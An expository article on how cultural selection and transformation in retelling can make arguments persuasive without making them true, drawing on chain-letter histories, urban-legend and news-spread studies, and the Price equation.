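# Cultural selection of arguments for persuasiveness rather than truth

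## What does it mean for an argument to be selected rather than designed?

Cultural selection is the process by which some versions of an idea become more common than others because people adopt and repeat them more often. People hear many arguments, forget most and retell a few in their own words, so a widely circulated argument has usually been retold by many people and outlasted many rival versions. If listeners mostly repeat the versions that convinced them, the surviving versions will be convincing, even if nobody designed them to be. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists who compare the growth of ideas with natural selection have disagreed for decades about whether the surviving arguments are also correct.

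### Soundness, persuasiveness and spread

*An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (Sperber, 2001) describes argumentation as defending a conclusion by appeal to premises that support it. Logicians call an argument sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Most arguments about science or politics cannot strictly meet that standard, because their premises only make the conclusion likely. For these arguments, it is enough that the premises are true and give good reason to accept the conclusion. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, someone who misreads a thermometer may be right that it is freezing outside.

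Persuasiveness is how likely an argument is to move a given audience towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. A proof that convinces mathematicians, for example, may not persuade a jury. Spread is the number of further people who come to hold and repeat an argument for each person who now does. Holding an argument here means knowing it well enough to retell it, with or without believing it. An argument becomes more common if its spread stays above one and dies out if it stays below one. Spread depends partly on persuasiveness, but also on whether people notice the argument, remember it and have occasion to bring it up.

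An argument can be sound, persuasive or widely repeated without being the other two. A sound two-hundred-page proof persuades almost nobody outside its field. Conversely, Sperber points out that some lies are more credible than some truths. And an accountant may use an excellent argument to convince a client to move the end of her company's tax year, but the client will never repeat the argument because nobody she knows has the same problem.

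Chain letters are a documented example of people repeating an argument they don't believe. These letters ask readers to make copies and send them on, and VanArsdale (1998), a mathematician, has built an archive of more than 900. Around 1990, one that promised good luck to those who copied it circulated in American publishing and entertainment, and it later reached Canadian legislators and London architects. Senders attached cover notes on office stationery, and nearly all the notes tried to be funny. One from May 1991 called the exercise idiocy. VanArsdale concludes that the senders mainly wanted to show whom they knew, and that their confessions of superstition were mostly cover for this. It is hard to infer motives from joking notes, and some senders may have been a little afraid. Still, many seem to have thought the argument for copying the letter was ridiculous and passed it on anyway.

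### Four ways to become persuasive

One reason an argument might convince nearly everyone who hears it is that its conclusion is true and the reasons for it are easy to check. Sperber gives the example of a recognised liar who can still convince an audience of a mathematical truth by setting out a clear proof. The audience doesn't need to trust the speaker if it can inspect the reasons, though how well listeners do this outside mathematics is a larger question.

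An argument may also be persuasive because someone designed it to persuade, whether or not they believed its conclusion. A barrister or an advertiser picks an argument for its effect on a particular audience, and may try several wordings before settling on one. Sperber offers a general reason to expect a good deal of this. Speakers gain when listeners accept a message that leads them to act as the speaker wishes, and although a true message is often the best way to achieve this, a false one sometimes works better.

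A person can rationalise alone. She already holds a belief, perhaps from upbringing or self-interest, and looks for reasons to justify it. She keeps only those that satisfy her, and the result may sound very good to others who share her starting point. She is sincere, but the belief came first, and if these reasons had failed she would probably have found others.

An argument can also be selected from among many versions. Suppose a few hundred residents of a town oppose a new reservoir, and each gives friends slightly different reasons, such as the cost, the lost footpath, or the engineer who once got a dam wrong somewhere else. The friends forget most of this and repeat whatever struck them. After some months, nearly every opponent gives the same vivid argument about the engineer, and it persuades almost anyone who hears it. No one wrote this argument. It was selected because each person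 passed on, in good faith, the best reason they had heard.

Selection requires that an argument exist in different versions, that retellings preserve some of the differences, and that some versions tend to be retold more than others. It doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or to intend to persuade. The sincerity of the people who make an argument is therefore evidence against design, but not against selection.

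Arguments are often both designed and selected. A speechwriter may craft a line that then competes with lines nobody crafted, and a rationalisation that satisfied one person can then undergo selection among thousands. Richard Dawkins (1991) allows for this in *Viruses of the Mind*, writing that new variants of an idea may be random or designed by people, and that those better at spreading will become more numerous in either case. Calling an argument selected therefore means that it is persuasive in good part because less persuasive versions were lost, whatever people intended.

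### The chain letter

Chain letters show selection unusually well because every copy is a written text and collectors have kept hundreds. They are also crude arguments. The premises are cases of people who prospered after copying the letter or suffered misfortune after ignoring it, and the conclusion is that the reader should copy it.

*The 'St Jude' mind virus* (Goodenough and Dawkins, 1994), published in *Nature*, reproduces a chain letter that Goodenough received in Vermont that March. The text also survives in The Paper Chain Letter Archive's *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994). In the letter, an office employee named Carl Dobbit forgets the letter and loses his job, then finds it again, mails twenty copies and gets a better job. Dolan Fairchild throws his copy away and dies nine days later. A young woman in California puts off retyping a faded copy and has expensive car trouble,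 then types the letter and gets a new car. The argument fails because readers could not trace these people and, even if every story were true, a few cases picked for their outcomes would not show that the letter had any effect.

Nobody wrote it in that form, either. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) compared 33 versions of the same letter from 1980 to 1995. Nearly all were photocopies of typescripts. They infer that people photocopied a letter until it was barely legible, then a recipient retyped it, introducing new errors and changes. The 33 versions had 15 different titles and gave the office employee 23 different names. To work out the family tree, they compressed the letters in pairs with a file-compression program. Two texts that share wording take up less space when compressed together than separately, and the size of the saving measures how closely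 they are related.

The tree establishes descent with variation, but it is less decisive about selection. Bennett and colleagues report that the parts a letter needs to be copied hardly changed, the misfortunes of those who broke the chain changed more, and unfamiliar names changed most. We would expect this pattern if letters that lost their instructions died out, but also if typists corrected mistakes in meaningful sentences and couldn't spot one in "Dadditt". Bennett and colleagues mention the second explanation themselves. Copyists certainly did make repairs. In an older letter, General Welch loses his life and receives money before "his death"; in later ones, Gene Welch loses his wife and the money arrives before "her death". Researchers dispute how much cultural change comes from such reshaping and how much from selection, and Nettle, in *What is cultural evolution like?*, doubts that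 cultural evolution is enough like genetic evolution to support a general theory.

Better evidence for selection comes from VanArsdale's dated letters, which show one version replacing the others. In May 1979 he received a copy with a new postscript reminding the reader to send no money and not to ignore the letter, and adding that it does work. In his archive, none of the three letters of this type from 1976 and 1977 has that postscript, but three of the seven from 1978 and 1979 do. All 160 letters he counts from 1980 to 2005 descend from the version with the postscript, though several had lost its last words. He thinks the addition looks like an offhand remark to a friend. He suggests that it worked because people glance at the foot of a letter to see who signed it, and there they found a reassurance that nobody was after their money.

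The postscript may not be the reason the letter spread, however. The same letters also included a new condition that the good luck would come only if the reader sent the letter on, and VanArsdale thinks it nearly impossible to say which change did more. Other odd phrases in the successful letter were copied along with it, though they probably had no effect. With selected texts in general, one can be fairly sure that something in the surviving version helped it spread without knowing what.

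The advantage need not be large, as VanArsdale shows with a simple calculation. Suppose five readers in every hundred obey the letter and send twenty copies each. A hundred letters then produce another hundred, and the number in circulation holds steady. If a small change of wording persuades one more reader in each hundred, six readers send 120 copies, and the number of letters grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. If a round takes a week, the new version doubles in under four weeks, and starting from twenty copies it would reach some 26 million in eighteen months. In practice growth slows earlier, because people who have already had the letter lose patience with it. But 99 readers in a hundred treat the two versions alike, so a copyist would be unlikely to notice the difference, let alone plan it.

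Well-meant changes could also fail to last. Copyists often cut the story of the man who threw the letter away and died, presumably because they did not want to threaten their friends with death. One family of letters without the story disappears from the archive after about 1983. VanArsdale suspects that the missing threat reduced its circulation, though he has only a handful of these letters, and two catchy new titles appeared at about the same time. Although copyists had been cutting the story for years, the letter that reached Vermont in 1994 still included it.

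From the whole archive, VanArsdale judges that very few changes increased circulation much, and that very few of those were meant to work the way they did. He guesses that people made thousands of substantial alterations every year. Most left no trace, so a reader who admires how cunningly the surviving letters play on hope and fear is seeing only the few versions that spread, out of a very large number.

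The chain letter is an imperfect model for arguments. It explicitly tells readers to copy it, which few arguments do, and people mostly retell arguments from memory instead of photocopying them. Its history also shows how it spread more than how persuasive it was, since many who sent their twenty copies probably did so just in case, without being convinced of anything.

### Dawkins, Popper and Campbell

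Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for anything that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a fashion or a theory. He wanted to separate the success of an idea from the good of the person who has it. The idea of celibacy, one of his examples, can pass from mind to mind even though it doesn't help those who adopt it to reproduce. In a 1991 essay he compared religious faith to a computer virus, which spreads only because it contains the instruction to spread it. He also expected ideas that support one another to spread together in what he called gangs (later writers say "memeplexes"). For instance, the belief that faith needs no evidence protects the other beliefs that come with it.

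The philosopher Karl Popper and, in 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell had already made much the same comparison, and both took it as grounds for hope. In Popper's account, scientists propose theories without being able to foresee how they will fare, critics try to refute them, and the theories that survive severe criticism tend over time to be nearer the truth. Campbell held that even our systematic methods of discovery came from earlier rounds of blind trial and selective retention.

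Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the same comparison. Dawkins argues that an idea's survival in many minds may show only that it is good at getting into them, while Popper and Campbell see survival under criticism as the best recommendation an idea can have. Percival's *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?* sides with Popper, arguing that truth and logic help a message to be copied, so absurd doctrines are at a disadvantage and scientific theories make better memes than religious ones. The chain letter is a difficult case for Percival because it circulated for most of a century, in numbers that VanArsdale puts in the billions, on the strength of stories nobody could check.

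The two camps are closer than this suggests. Dawkins exempts science because, he argues, scientists select ideas for testability and evidential support. Popper knew that believers can shield a theory from refutation. Percival cites the Jehovah's Witnesses, who predicted that the world would end in 1914 and later reinterpreted 1914 as the year of Christ's coronation in heaven. Both sides could accept that which ideas survive depends on who discards them and why. Selection by critics who discard theories for failing tests will have different results from selection by readers who discard letters for being dull.

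Some people argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and others that this danger is remote or imaginary. How much of the persuasiveness of each side's arguments comes from their being right, and how much from people repeating the convincing versions and forgetting the rest?

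## How can arguments become persuasive when nobody is trying to make them so?

In the imaginary town that opposed a reservoir, the argument about the engineer might have begun as a careful one. Suppose a retired surveyor told a public meeting that the engineer had underestimated seepage at a smaller dam in another county, that repairs had cost two million pounds, and that the council should therefore pay for an independent survey before voting. A baker in the audience later remembered only that the engineer's last dam had leaked. She mentioned this to a customer, who told his brother that it had failed. The brother, whose children went to the school below the site, told the other parents that a man whose last dam failed was about to build one above a school.

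The parents' version will probably persuade more people than the surveyor did, although its main premise is false, since the dam leaked but never failed. Nobody lied or tried to improve the argument. Cultural selection played a part, because the town heard a dozen arguments against the reservoir and kept repeating this one. But people also changed the argument as they rebuilt it from memory, and most of the changes made the dam sound more dangerous. This kind of change, which often runs in a predictable direction, is called transformation.

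### Noticing, remembering, accepting and retelling

To pass an argument on, a listener must notice it, remember it, usually accept it, and then find an occasion to repeat it. Some listeners drop out at each stage, and these losses multiply, so an argument that does badly at one stage can fail to spread even if it does well at all the others.

Suppose each person who repeats an argument tells twenty others. Half of them pay attention, two in five of those can still reconstruct the argument a month later, half of those accept it, and half of those who accept it repeat it. Each reteller then produces 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 new reteller, so their number holds steady. A more careful version convinces eight in ten of those who remember it instead of half, but only one in five of those who pay attention remember it. Each reteller produces 0.8 new ones, so a hundred dwindle to about eleven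 after ten rounds, and this more persuasive version eventually disappears. A cruder version convinces half of those who remember it, as the original does, but three in five remember it. Each reteller produces 1.5 new ones, so a hundred become more than 5,700 after ten rounds.

Those figures are invented, but psychologists have tried to study some of the stages separately. Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, distinguish three phases, in which people choose what to receive, store it in memory and retrieve it, and choose what to transmit. Their scheme has no separate phase for acceptance, which matters less for an urban legend than for an argument. People sometimes pass on even an argument without accepting it, as the joking senders of the chain letter did.

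Content that has an advantage at one stage of transmission, such as recall, may have none at another. In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015), sixty people retold urban legends from memory, and they retold legends about social relationships more accurately than legends about physical danger. But when thirty other people judged which legends they would like to read and which they would pass on, there was no significant difference between the two types. With only thirty people, the study could easily have missed a modest preference.

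In psychology, a content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) review five that affect stories. People favour information about survival, information about other people, emotional material, ideas that break one or two ordinary expectations (such as a tree that listens), and material that fits a stereotype. None of these is a preference for accuracy, though that may partly reflect what experimenters have chosen to look for.

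Selection makes arguments more persuasive only to the extent that people repeat what convinced them, or what they have seen convince others. Someone who argues about a reservoir every week will learn which reasons persuade people. If her neighbours shrug when she mentions the cost but go quiet when she mentions the school, she will probably mention the school first next time. This is slightly deliberate, but she is only choosing among reasons she has come across, and she may sincerely think the one people respond to is the best.

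### Ideas rebuilt in each mind

The stages above treat an argument as something that people either pass on or lose. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that this misses much of what happens, because a great deal of culture doesn't spread by copying. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but she can't observe its meaning. She hears an adult say it about a terrier and has to work out that it covers poodles but not cats. Similarly, a student who sees a lecturer misspell a word will often write it correctly in his own notes. Both use what they hear or see as evidence and construct the idea themselves.

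Claidière and colleagues argue that so much rebuilding often makes ideas more stable. Students who know how to spell a word will turn different lecturers' misspellings into the same correct spelling, whereas if they only copied, each mistake would persist in every later set of notes. Claidière and colleagues call a form on which rebuilt versions converge an attractor. For example, human eyes pick out much the same central shade of red, so children who hear the word used of different reds end up with nearly the same meaning. People vary more in what they mean by "crimson". Attractors can also come from outside the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) points out that if a common engineering problem has only a few good solutions that are easy to work out, people will keep arriving at them without copying one another closely.

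Claidière and colleagues show with made-up figures how strong this effect can be. English speakers borrowed the word "data" from Latin, and some say "dar-ta" while others say "day-ta", which fits English better. Suppose each utterance of either form leads to five more of the same form in the next round, so that neither is better at reproducing itself. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four utterances of "day-ta", as listeners adjust the word to their own language, while each "day-ta" leads to only a tenth of a "dar-ta". If L is the number of Latin-sounding utterances and E the number of English-sounding ones, then:

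next L = 5L + 0.1E

next E = 4L + 5E

The ratio of English-sounding utterances (E) to Latin-sounding ones (L) settles where its square equals 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40. That is about 6.3 English-sounding utterances for each Latin-sounding one, or 86 per cent of the total. The English-sounding form reaches that share in about forty rounds even if it starts at one utterance in a thousand. The Latin-sounding form is more influential, since each utterance of it leads to nine others, compared with 5.1 for the English-sounding form, but it ends up less common because nearly half of those nine are English-sounding.

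The dam story could behave the same way. However often people repeat that the dam leaked, some listeners will come away thinking that it failed, while the reverse will hardly ever happen. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) recounts a grimmer case from the Detroit race riot of 1943. People in white districts heard first that a woman had been raped on a bridge, then that she was dead, and later that her attacker had thrown her baby into the river. Black residents heard that white sailors had thrown a black baby from the bridge. The rumour may have crossed from one side to the other, but the fact that two hostile groups ended up with almost the same story, with the roles reversed, suggests that people's sense of what is most outrageous did much to shape it.

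Rebuilding can also produce something that looks designed. Claidière and colleagues give the example of portraits. Where custom leaves painters free to choose, sitters tend over time to look straight at the viewer, even if no painter plans the trend, and humans are particularly sensitive to a direct gaze. On this account, selection is a special case in which a form becomes common mainly because it is good at producing more of itself.

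### One pattern, two explanations

The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two processes. As Nettle explains in *What is cultural evolution like?*, the total change in a trait is a part due to selection plus a part due to average transformation. Suppose we score versions of the dam story for how alarming they are. Half the tellers have a mild version that scores 2 and half have an alarming one that scores 6, so the average is 4. Each mild teller produces one new teller, and each alarming teller produces three. If everyone repeated the story exactly, the new average would be (2 + 6 + 6 + 6) ÷ 4 = 5, a rise of one point due to selection. If each new teller also exaggerated by half a point, transformation would raise the average to 5.5. Someone who knew only that the average had risen from 4 to 5.5 couldn't tell how much each process had contributed.

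Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, makes the same point with a simulation. Everyone in a population has a trait that can take values from 0 to 100, and the values start near 10. In each round, newcomers copy someone's value and then alter it. The average climbs to 100 if they copy the person with the highest value and make random errors, but also if they copy people at random and their alterations tend upwards. Mesoudi concludes that the spread of a tool, a folk tale or a belief is not in itself evidence of selection. He applies this to the portraits, where the trend would look the same whether painters each turned their sitters' eyes towards the viewer or beginners preferred to copy painters who already did so.

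Some tests can help distinguish selection from transformation, though none is decisive. In Mesoudi's model, selection works faster in a larger population because there are more variants to choose from, while the speed of transformation doesn't depend on population size. Population size seems to affect how fast some technologies develop, while one study of folk tales found no such effect. But past populations are hard to count. Researchers have had less success using the shape of the curve as a trait spreads. Selection typically produces an S-shaped curve, but transformation can too if some people are more inclined than others to change what they hear.

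Detailed historical records, where they exist, provide better evidence of selection. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the sound holes of violins and their ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which carry sound much more effectively. Mesoudi describes a study that measured the holes and found that the changes in each generation were small enough to have been accidents of workmanship. Makers copied the instruments that happened to sound better. In the early nineteenth century, Savart and Chanot tried to design better violins from scientific principles, but theirs sounded worse and nobody followed them. This is strong evidence that selection occurred and that it can produce a design its makers don't understand.

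It would be hard to do the same for most arguments, because people rarely record the versions they reject. The distinction still matters in practice. Selection needs many tellings and discarded versions, but it can assemble an argument that no single person would have thought of. A handful of people can turn an argument into its most natural form within a few weeks as they rebuild it. The distinction probably also affects whether corrections last. If a mistake in one popular version has spread by selection, correcting that version may get rid of it, but if people tend to make the mistake whenever they rebuild the argument, they will keep putting it back.

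The same preference probably drives both processes in many cases. Someone who finds danger interesting may exaggerate it when retelling a story, and may also choose the most dangerous-sounding story to retell. Mesoudi cites Eriksson and Coultas as having found that people made disgusting stories more disgusting and also preferred to receive and pass on the disgusting versions.

### Is there anything there to select?

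Some scholars reject the comparison with evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fracchia and Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has nothing equivalent to biological reproduction or natural selection. They thought that forcing culture into an evolutionary scheme leaves out power and history, which provide most of the explanation. In the town, for instance, the brother's version might have spread because he chairs the school governors and everyone has to listen to him. *Culture does evolve* replies that evolutionary theory has shown general explanations and particular histories to be compatible, for cultures as well as for species.

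A more specific problem with Dawkins's memes is that ideas don't come in separate units with clear parents. A person may come to believe in God after meeting several believers, none of whom is the sole source. Ideas also depend on each other, so nobody can learn the theory of relativity without a good deal of other physics. Nettle adds that people influence each other. He and his collaborator Melissa Bateson have reshaped each other's scientific ideas for so long that she would count as one of her own cultural grandparents. He also describes his local cross-country running league, whose rules have become intricate and well suited to their purpose over 120 years. The region has only ever had one such league, so its rules had no obvious rivals to outcompete. Instead, a committee met each year, discussed what had gone wrong, and changed the rules.

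A related objection is that people usually change an argument with some aim in mind. Genetic mutations are roughly random with respect to what an organism needs, which is why biologists rely on selection to explain good design. People also pass on improvements they made themselves, whereas an animal doesn't pass its scars to its young. If new versions of an argument are already good when they first appear, selection explains less of their quality.

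It isn't clear how to measure whether people copy an idea accurately. Bourrat and Charbonneau (2022) argue that the answer depends on how finely the researcher describes the idea. Biologists have a natural level of description because genes pass from parent to offspring, but researchers who study culture have to choose one. If the argument is described only as the claim that the engineer is incompetent, then the baker, the customer and the brother all passed on the same argument, but a more detailed description would show that each of them changed it.

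These objections seriously weaken the theory that ideas replicate as genes do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that few researchers in the field now believe that cultural replicators are widespread. The objections do much less to weaken the claim that arguments can become persuasive without a designer. An argument that comes from several sources and has no clear boundaries can still exist in rival versions, some of which are retold more often than others. But when copying is loose, selection has to be stronger to have a lasting effect, and transformation accounts for more of the change.

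Deliberate improvement is a harder objection to set aside, but someone who improves an argument usually sees only her own small change. She can't foresee which of the thousands of changes other people make will last, so the resulting argument may owe little to anyone's plan. The objections do mean that any estimate of how strongly selection has shaped a particular argument will be rough, because nobody can count an argument's descendants as a biologist counts offspring. It would also be a mistake to picture ideas as manipulating their hosts. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one can describe scientific change as a struggle among selfish memes, but that one can equally well say scientists accept theories for their explanatory power and elegance.

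### Evidence from stories and news

Bloodletting is a good test because it was popular for centuries and mostly did patients no good. Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) found it in many unrelated cultures, which used it for different complaints and in different ways, so it is unlikely to have spread just because European physicians recommended it. They then ran transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. Mesoudi reports that stories with bloodletting were more memorable and lasted longer than equivalent stories with other treatments, and that stories about accidental cuts sometimes turned into stories about bloodletting.

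Mesoudi takes the experiments as support for transformation, and the change from accident to treatment does look like transformation. The other result could equally be due to selection outside the laboratory, because stories that people remember better will outlast others. Since bloodletting is useless, it can't have been selected for medical benefit, but it could still have been selected for being memorable.

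Nettle argues more generally that simple chain experiments, which researchers have recently also run with language models instead of people, rule out selection by design. Each participant has exactly one predecessor and one successor, so no version of the story can have more successors than another, and any change must be transformation. This is right if we count whole stories. If we count the details within a story, some survive and others die out, which looks like selection.

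In an experiment, Bebbington and colleagues (2017) passed a story containing good, bad and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people each. The bad events survived better than the good ones, which resembles selection. People also increasingly retold the ambiguous events as bad, which is plainly transformation. Both processes made the story gloomier, even though nobody was trying to frighten anyone.

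Heath and colleagues came closer to testing selection between rival versions. They asked whether urban legends succeed because they seem true and useful or because they provoke emotion, and they studied disgust because it seemed the least obvious emotion for people to enjoy sharing. In their first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends, 76 of which contained something disgusting. In the full analysis, the students were more willing to pass on legends that were interesting (coefficient 0.49), plausible (0.34) or disgusting (0.27). Including a moral or practical information made no difference. Disgust had no clear effect when the researchers analysed the emotions alone. An effect appeared only when they also controlled for how plausible and informative the legends were, perhaps because the most disgusting ones were hard to believe.

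In their second study, an experiment, Heath and colleagues wrote mild, medium and strong versions of twelve legends, and 42 students each read one of the three sets. In one legend, a man buys a soda with a dead rat in the bottle. In the mild version he smells it and doesn't drink, in the medium version he drinks the liquid, and in the strong version he also swallows pieces of the rat. Students were more willing to pass on the strong versions than the medium or mild ones, which did not differ significantly.

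For six of the twelve legends, the strong version was the one already in circulation, and the researchers said they had trouble imagining anything worse. We would expect this if earlier tellers had made those legends nearly as disgusting as they could be. In a third study, legends with more disgusting elements appeared on more websites. The websites show what people actually kept and published, whereas the students only said what they would pass on, but a count of websites can't show that disgust caused the legends to spread.

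The largest study of spread outside the laboratory, *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), traced about 126,000 cascades of news on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is one post and all the reposts that descend from it. About three million people took part, and six fact-checking organisations had judged whether the stories were true. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be reposted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate, so the difference came from human choices. False stories were also more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

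The study also found that false stories spread through longer and broader cascades of reposts. Juul and Ugander (2021) showed that this was almost entirely because their cascades were larger, and a large cascade is nearly always longer and broader than a small one. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape nearly vanished. True and false news therefore seem to spread by much the same process, except that people are somewhat more likely to pass on false news. As with the postscript to the chain letter, a small difference at each step is enough to produce a large difference in the total.

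These results do not show that falsehood generally spreads faster than truth. The sample consisted of stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, presumably because there was some doubt about them, so it left out most ordinary accurate reporting. The reposts also did not show whether people believed what they were sharing.

### How much political arguments differ

Nearly all of this evidence concerns stories and news, which people share partly for entertainment. Arguments may be different, since listeners can object to bad ones, and in experiments with logic puzzles the right answer often spreads through discussion. Selection can have much effect only if arguments for the same conclusion differ enough in persuasiveness, so it helps to know how large those differences are.

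Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, compared the persuasiveness of different types of argument in British politics. They took twelve issues, including a third runway at Heathrow, a sugar tax and the renewal of Trident nuclear weapons, and fourteen types of argument they had found in parliamentary debates. They wrote one argument of each type for each side of each issue, 336 in total. Survey respondents then saw the arguments in pairs and said which was more persuasive.

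The types of argument differed only modestly in average persuasiveness. Appeals to expert authority were among the strongest, and personal attacks and metaphors were the weakest. Individual arguments of the same type differed much more. Some appeals to authority were among the least persuasive of all, and comparisons with other countries appeared near both the top and the bottom of the ranking. People may be poor judges of what persuades them, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with different respondents. The arguments that the first group had rated as more persuasive also changed the second group's stated opinions more.

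A speechwriter who knows which types of argument usually work therefore still can't predict very well whether a particular one will. If hundreds of people try out different arguments on their neighbours and repeat the ones that work, this selection may produce a very strong argument that no theory of rhetoric would have picked out. However, the experiment measured only persuasiveness. Respondents didn't have to remember the arguments a month later or decide whether to bring them up in conversation, so people might never retell an argument that won most of its comparisons.

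### Bad methods and ready answers

Selection can shape the way people produce arguments as well as the arguments themselves. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a model in which laboratories differ in how much effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false findings, but also fewer studies. Journals mostly publish positive results, and laboratories that publish more are more likely to train the people who start new laboratories. The new laboratories inherit their teachers' methods with small changes. Effort falls over many rounds and the share of published findings that are false rises, although no scientist in the model cheats or means to be careless. When Smaldino and McElreath added scientists who repeat earlier studies to check them, effort still fell, but more slowly.

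The model shows that this could happen, assuming that careers depend mainly on the number of publications. Smaldino and McElreath also offer some evidence from real research. They gathered reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, covering about half a century of work in the social and behavioural sciences. Power to detect small effects averaged only about 24 per cent and hadn't improved, although critics had complained about it throughout. To an outsider, a field that steadily produces striking but unreliable findings might look as if someone had set out to mislead the public.

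Some belief systems seem even more cunningly made, because they let believers answer critics by treating apparent evidence against the belief as support for it. The philosophers Boudry and Braeckman discuss several examples in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011) and in *How Convenient!* (2012). A psychoanalyst can explain a patient's objections to the theory as resistance, which the theory predicts. A believer in a conspiracy can explain the lack of evidence as the work of the conspirators. Some parapsychologists say that telepathy fails in the presence of sceptics because doubt interferes with it.

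Boudry and Braeckman suggest that many of the answers believers give to objections owe more to cultural selection than to deliberate attempts to escape refutation, though some believers probably did invent them for that purpose. People have put forward many strange theories. Those that had no answer to the obvious objections lost their followers, so the theories that survive for philosophers to study tend to have one. Each believer may just have found the answer convincing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on examples of successful systems. A proper test would also need to check whether failed systems lacked such answers, which is difficult because few people record the doctrines of movements that collapse early.

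Defenders of a true theory that has been criticized for decades will also have collected answers to their critics, so having a ready answer is not in itself a sign that something is wrong. If someone objects that we would feel the Earth moving, an astronomer can reply at once that passengers on a smoothly moving ship don't feel its motion either. Anyone can check that reply on a ship, and it could have turned out to be false. The psychoanalyst's reply, by contrast, works equally well against every objection, including a correct one.

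## When does selection for spread favour true conclusions?

The astronomer's reply about the moving ship and the psychoanalyst's reply about resistance have both satisfied believers for a long time, so we can't distinguish them by popularity alone. Sound arguments become more common relative to unsound ones if people retell them more often, but they can lose that advantage if people damage them in the retelling. George Price's equation shows how the two effects combine by splitting any change into selection and transformation.

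### The Price equation

Give every argument in circulation a score, z, of 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is not. The average score is then the share of arguments that are sound. Let w be an argument's spread over one round of retelling. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, writes the equation in a form equivalent to this:

average w × change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

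The first term on the right is the covariance of spread and soundness, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. For each argument, we multiply the difference between its spread and the average spread by the difference between its soundness and the average soundness, then average these products. The covariance is positive if sound arguments spread faster than unsound ones and negative if they spread more slowly.

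In the second term, Δz is the change in score from a teller to someone who learns the argument from her. It is −1 when a sound argument becomes unsound and +1 when the learner repairs an unsound one. E is the average over all tellers, taken after multiplying each change by spread.

If people retell arguments without changing them, the second term is zero, and the change in the sound share equals the covariance divided by the average spread. Suppose half the arguments are sound, and people retell each sound argument 1.2 times per round and each unsound argument 1.1 times. The average spread is 1.15. Sound arguments are 0.05 above average in spread and 0.5 above average in soundness, and unsound arguments are below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Dividing by 1.15 gives about 0.022, so the sound share rises from 50 to 52.2 per cent. At the same rates of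 spread, it would reach 70 per cent after ten rounds and 85 per cent after twenty.

The Price equation correctly describes any change but can't predict one, because it follows from the definitions of its terms (Gardner, 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). Critics have compared it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know that. For arguments, the equivalent lesson is that selection favours soundness only to the extent that people repeat sound arguments more often than unsound ones.

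### Damage in retelling

Making a sound argument unsound is usually easier than correcting an unsound one. The surveyor's case against the reservoir went wrong when "leaked" became "failed", and parents who heard the later version couldn't have corrected it without looking up the dam's history.

In the example above, suppose that one in every 24 retellings of a sound argument loses something the argument needs, and that nobody repairs unsound ones. The second term is −(0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 24), or −0.025, which cancels the covariance. The sound share stays at 50 per cent, although people still prefer to retell sound arguments. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of standstill as a balance between selective improvement and decay in transmission. If one retelling in ten loses something essential, the sound share falls to 47 per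 cent in a single round. At any loss rate above one in twelve, the share eventually falls to almost zero, because each sound argument leaves fewer than 1.1 sound successors, while each unsound argument leaves 1.1 unsound ones.

Nettle simulated a similar conflict with a thousand singers over twenty generations. Singers with complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity. But the pupils forgot some of the surprising notes and replaced them with obvious ones, so the songs became steadily simpler.

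The second term multiplies each change by spread, so damage to an argument matters only if people retell the damaged version. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) illustrates this with sick animals that would have had very abnormal offspring but have none. Similarly, a listener who badly garbles an argument and never repeats it does not reduce the share of sound versions. Changes do harm when they leave an argument unsound but still worth repeating.

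Retelling can also make an argument more accurate. A mathematician who explains a colleague's proof to a class may notice a gap and fill it. Whether retelling improves or reduces accuracy depends largely on how much the people retelling an argument know about its subject.

### When stronger selection reverses weaker selection

So far we have assumed that all sound arguments spread equally well. In practice, both sound and unsound arguments range from dull to gripping. If people retell only the most persuasive arguments they hear, each group's average persuasiveness matters less than how many exceptionally persuasive arguments it contains.

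Mild selection for persuasiveness can favour sound arguments even when stronger selection would favour unsound ones. Suppose there are equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, and that persuasiveness, scored on an arbitrary scale, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each group. Sound arguments have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary, of 1. Unsound arguments have a lower mean, 0, but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If people retell only arguments that score above 1, about 55 per cent of those retold are sound. If they retell only those above 3, about 21 per cent are.

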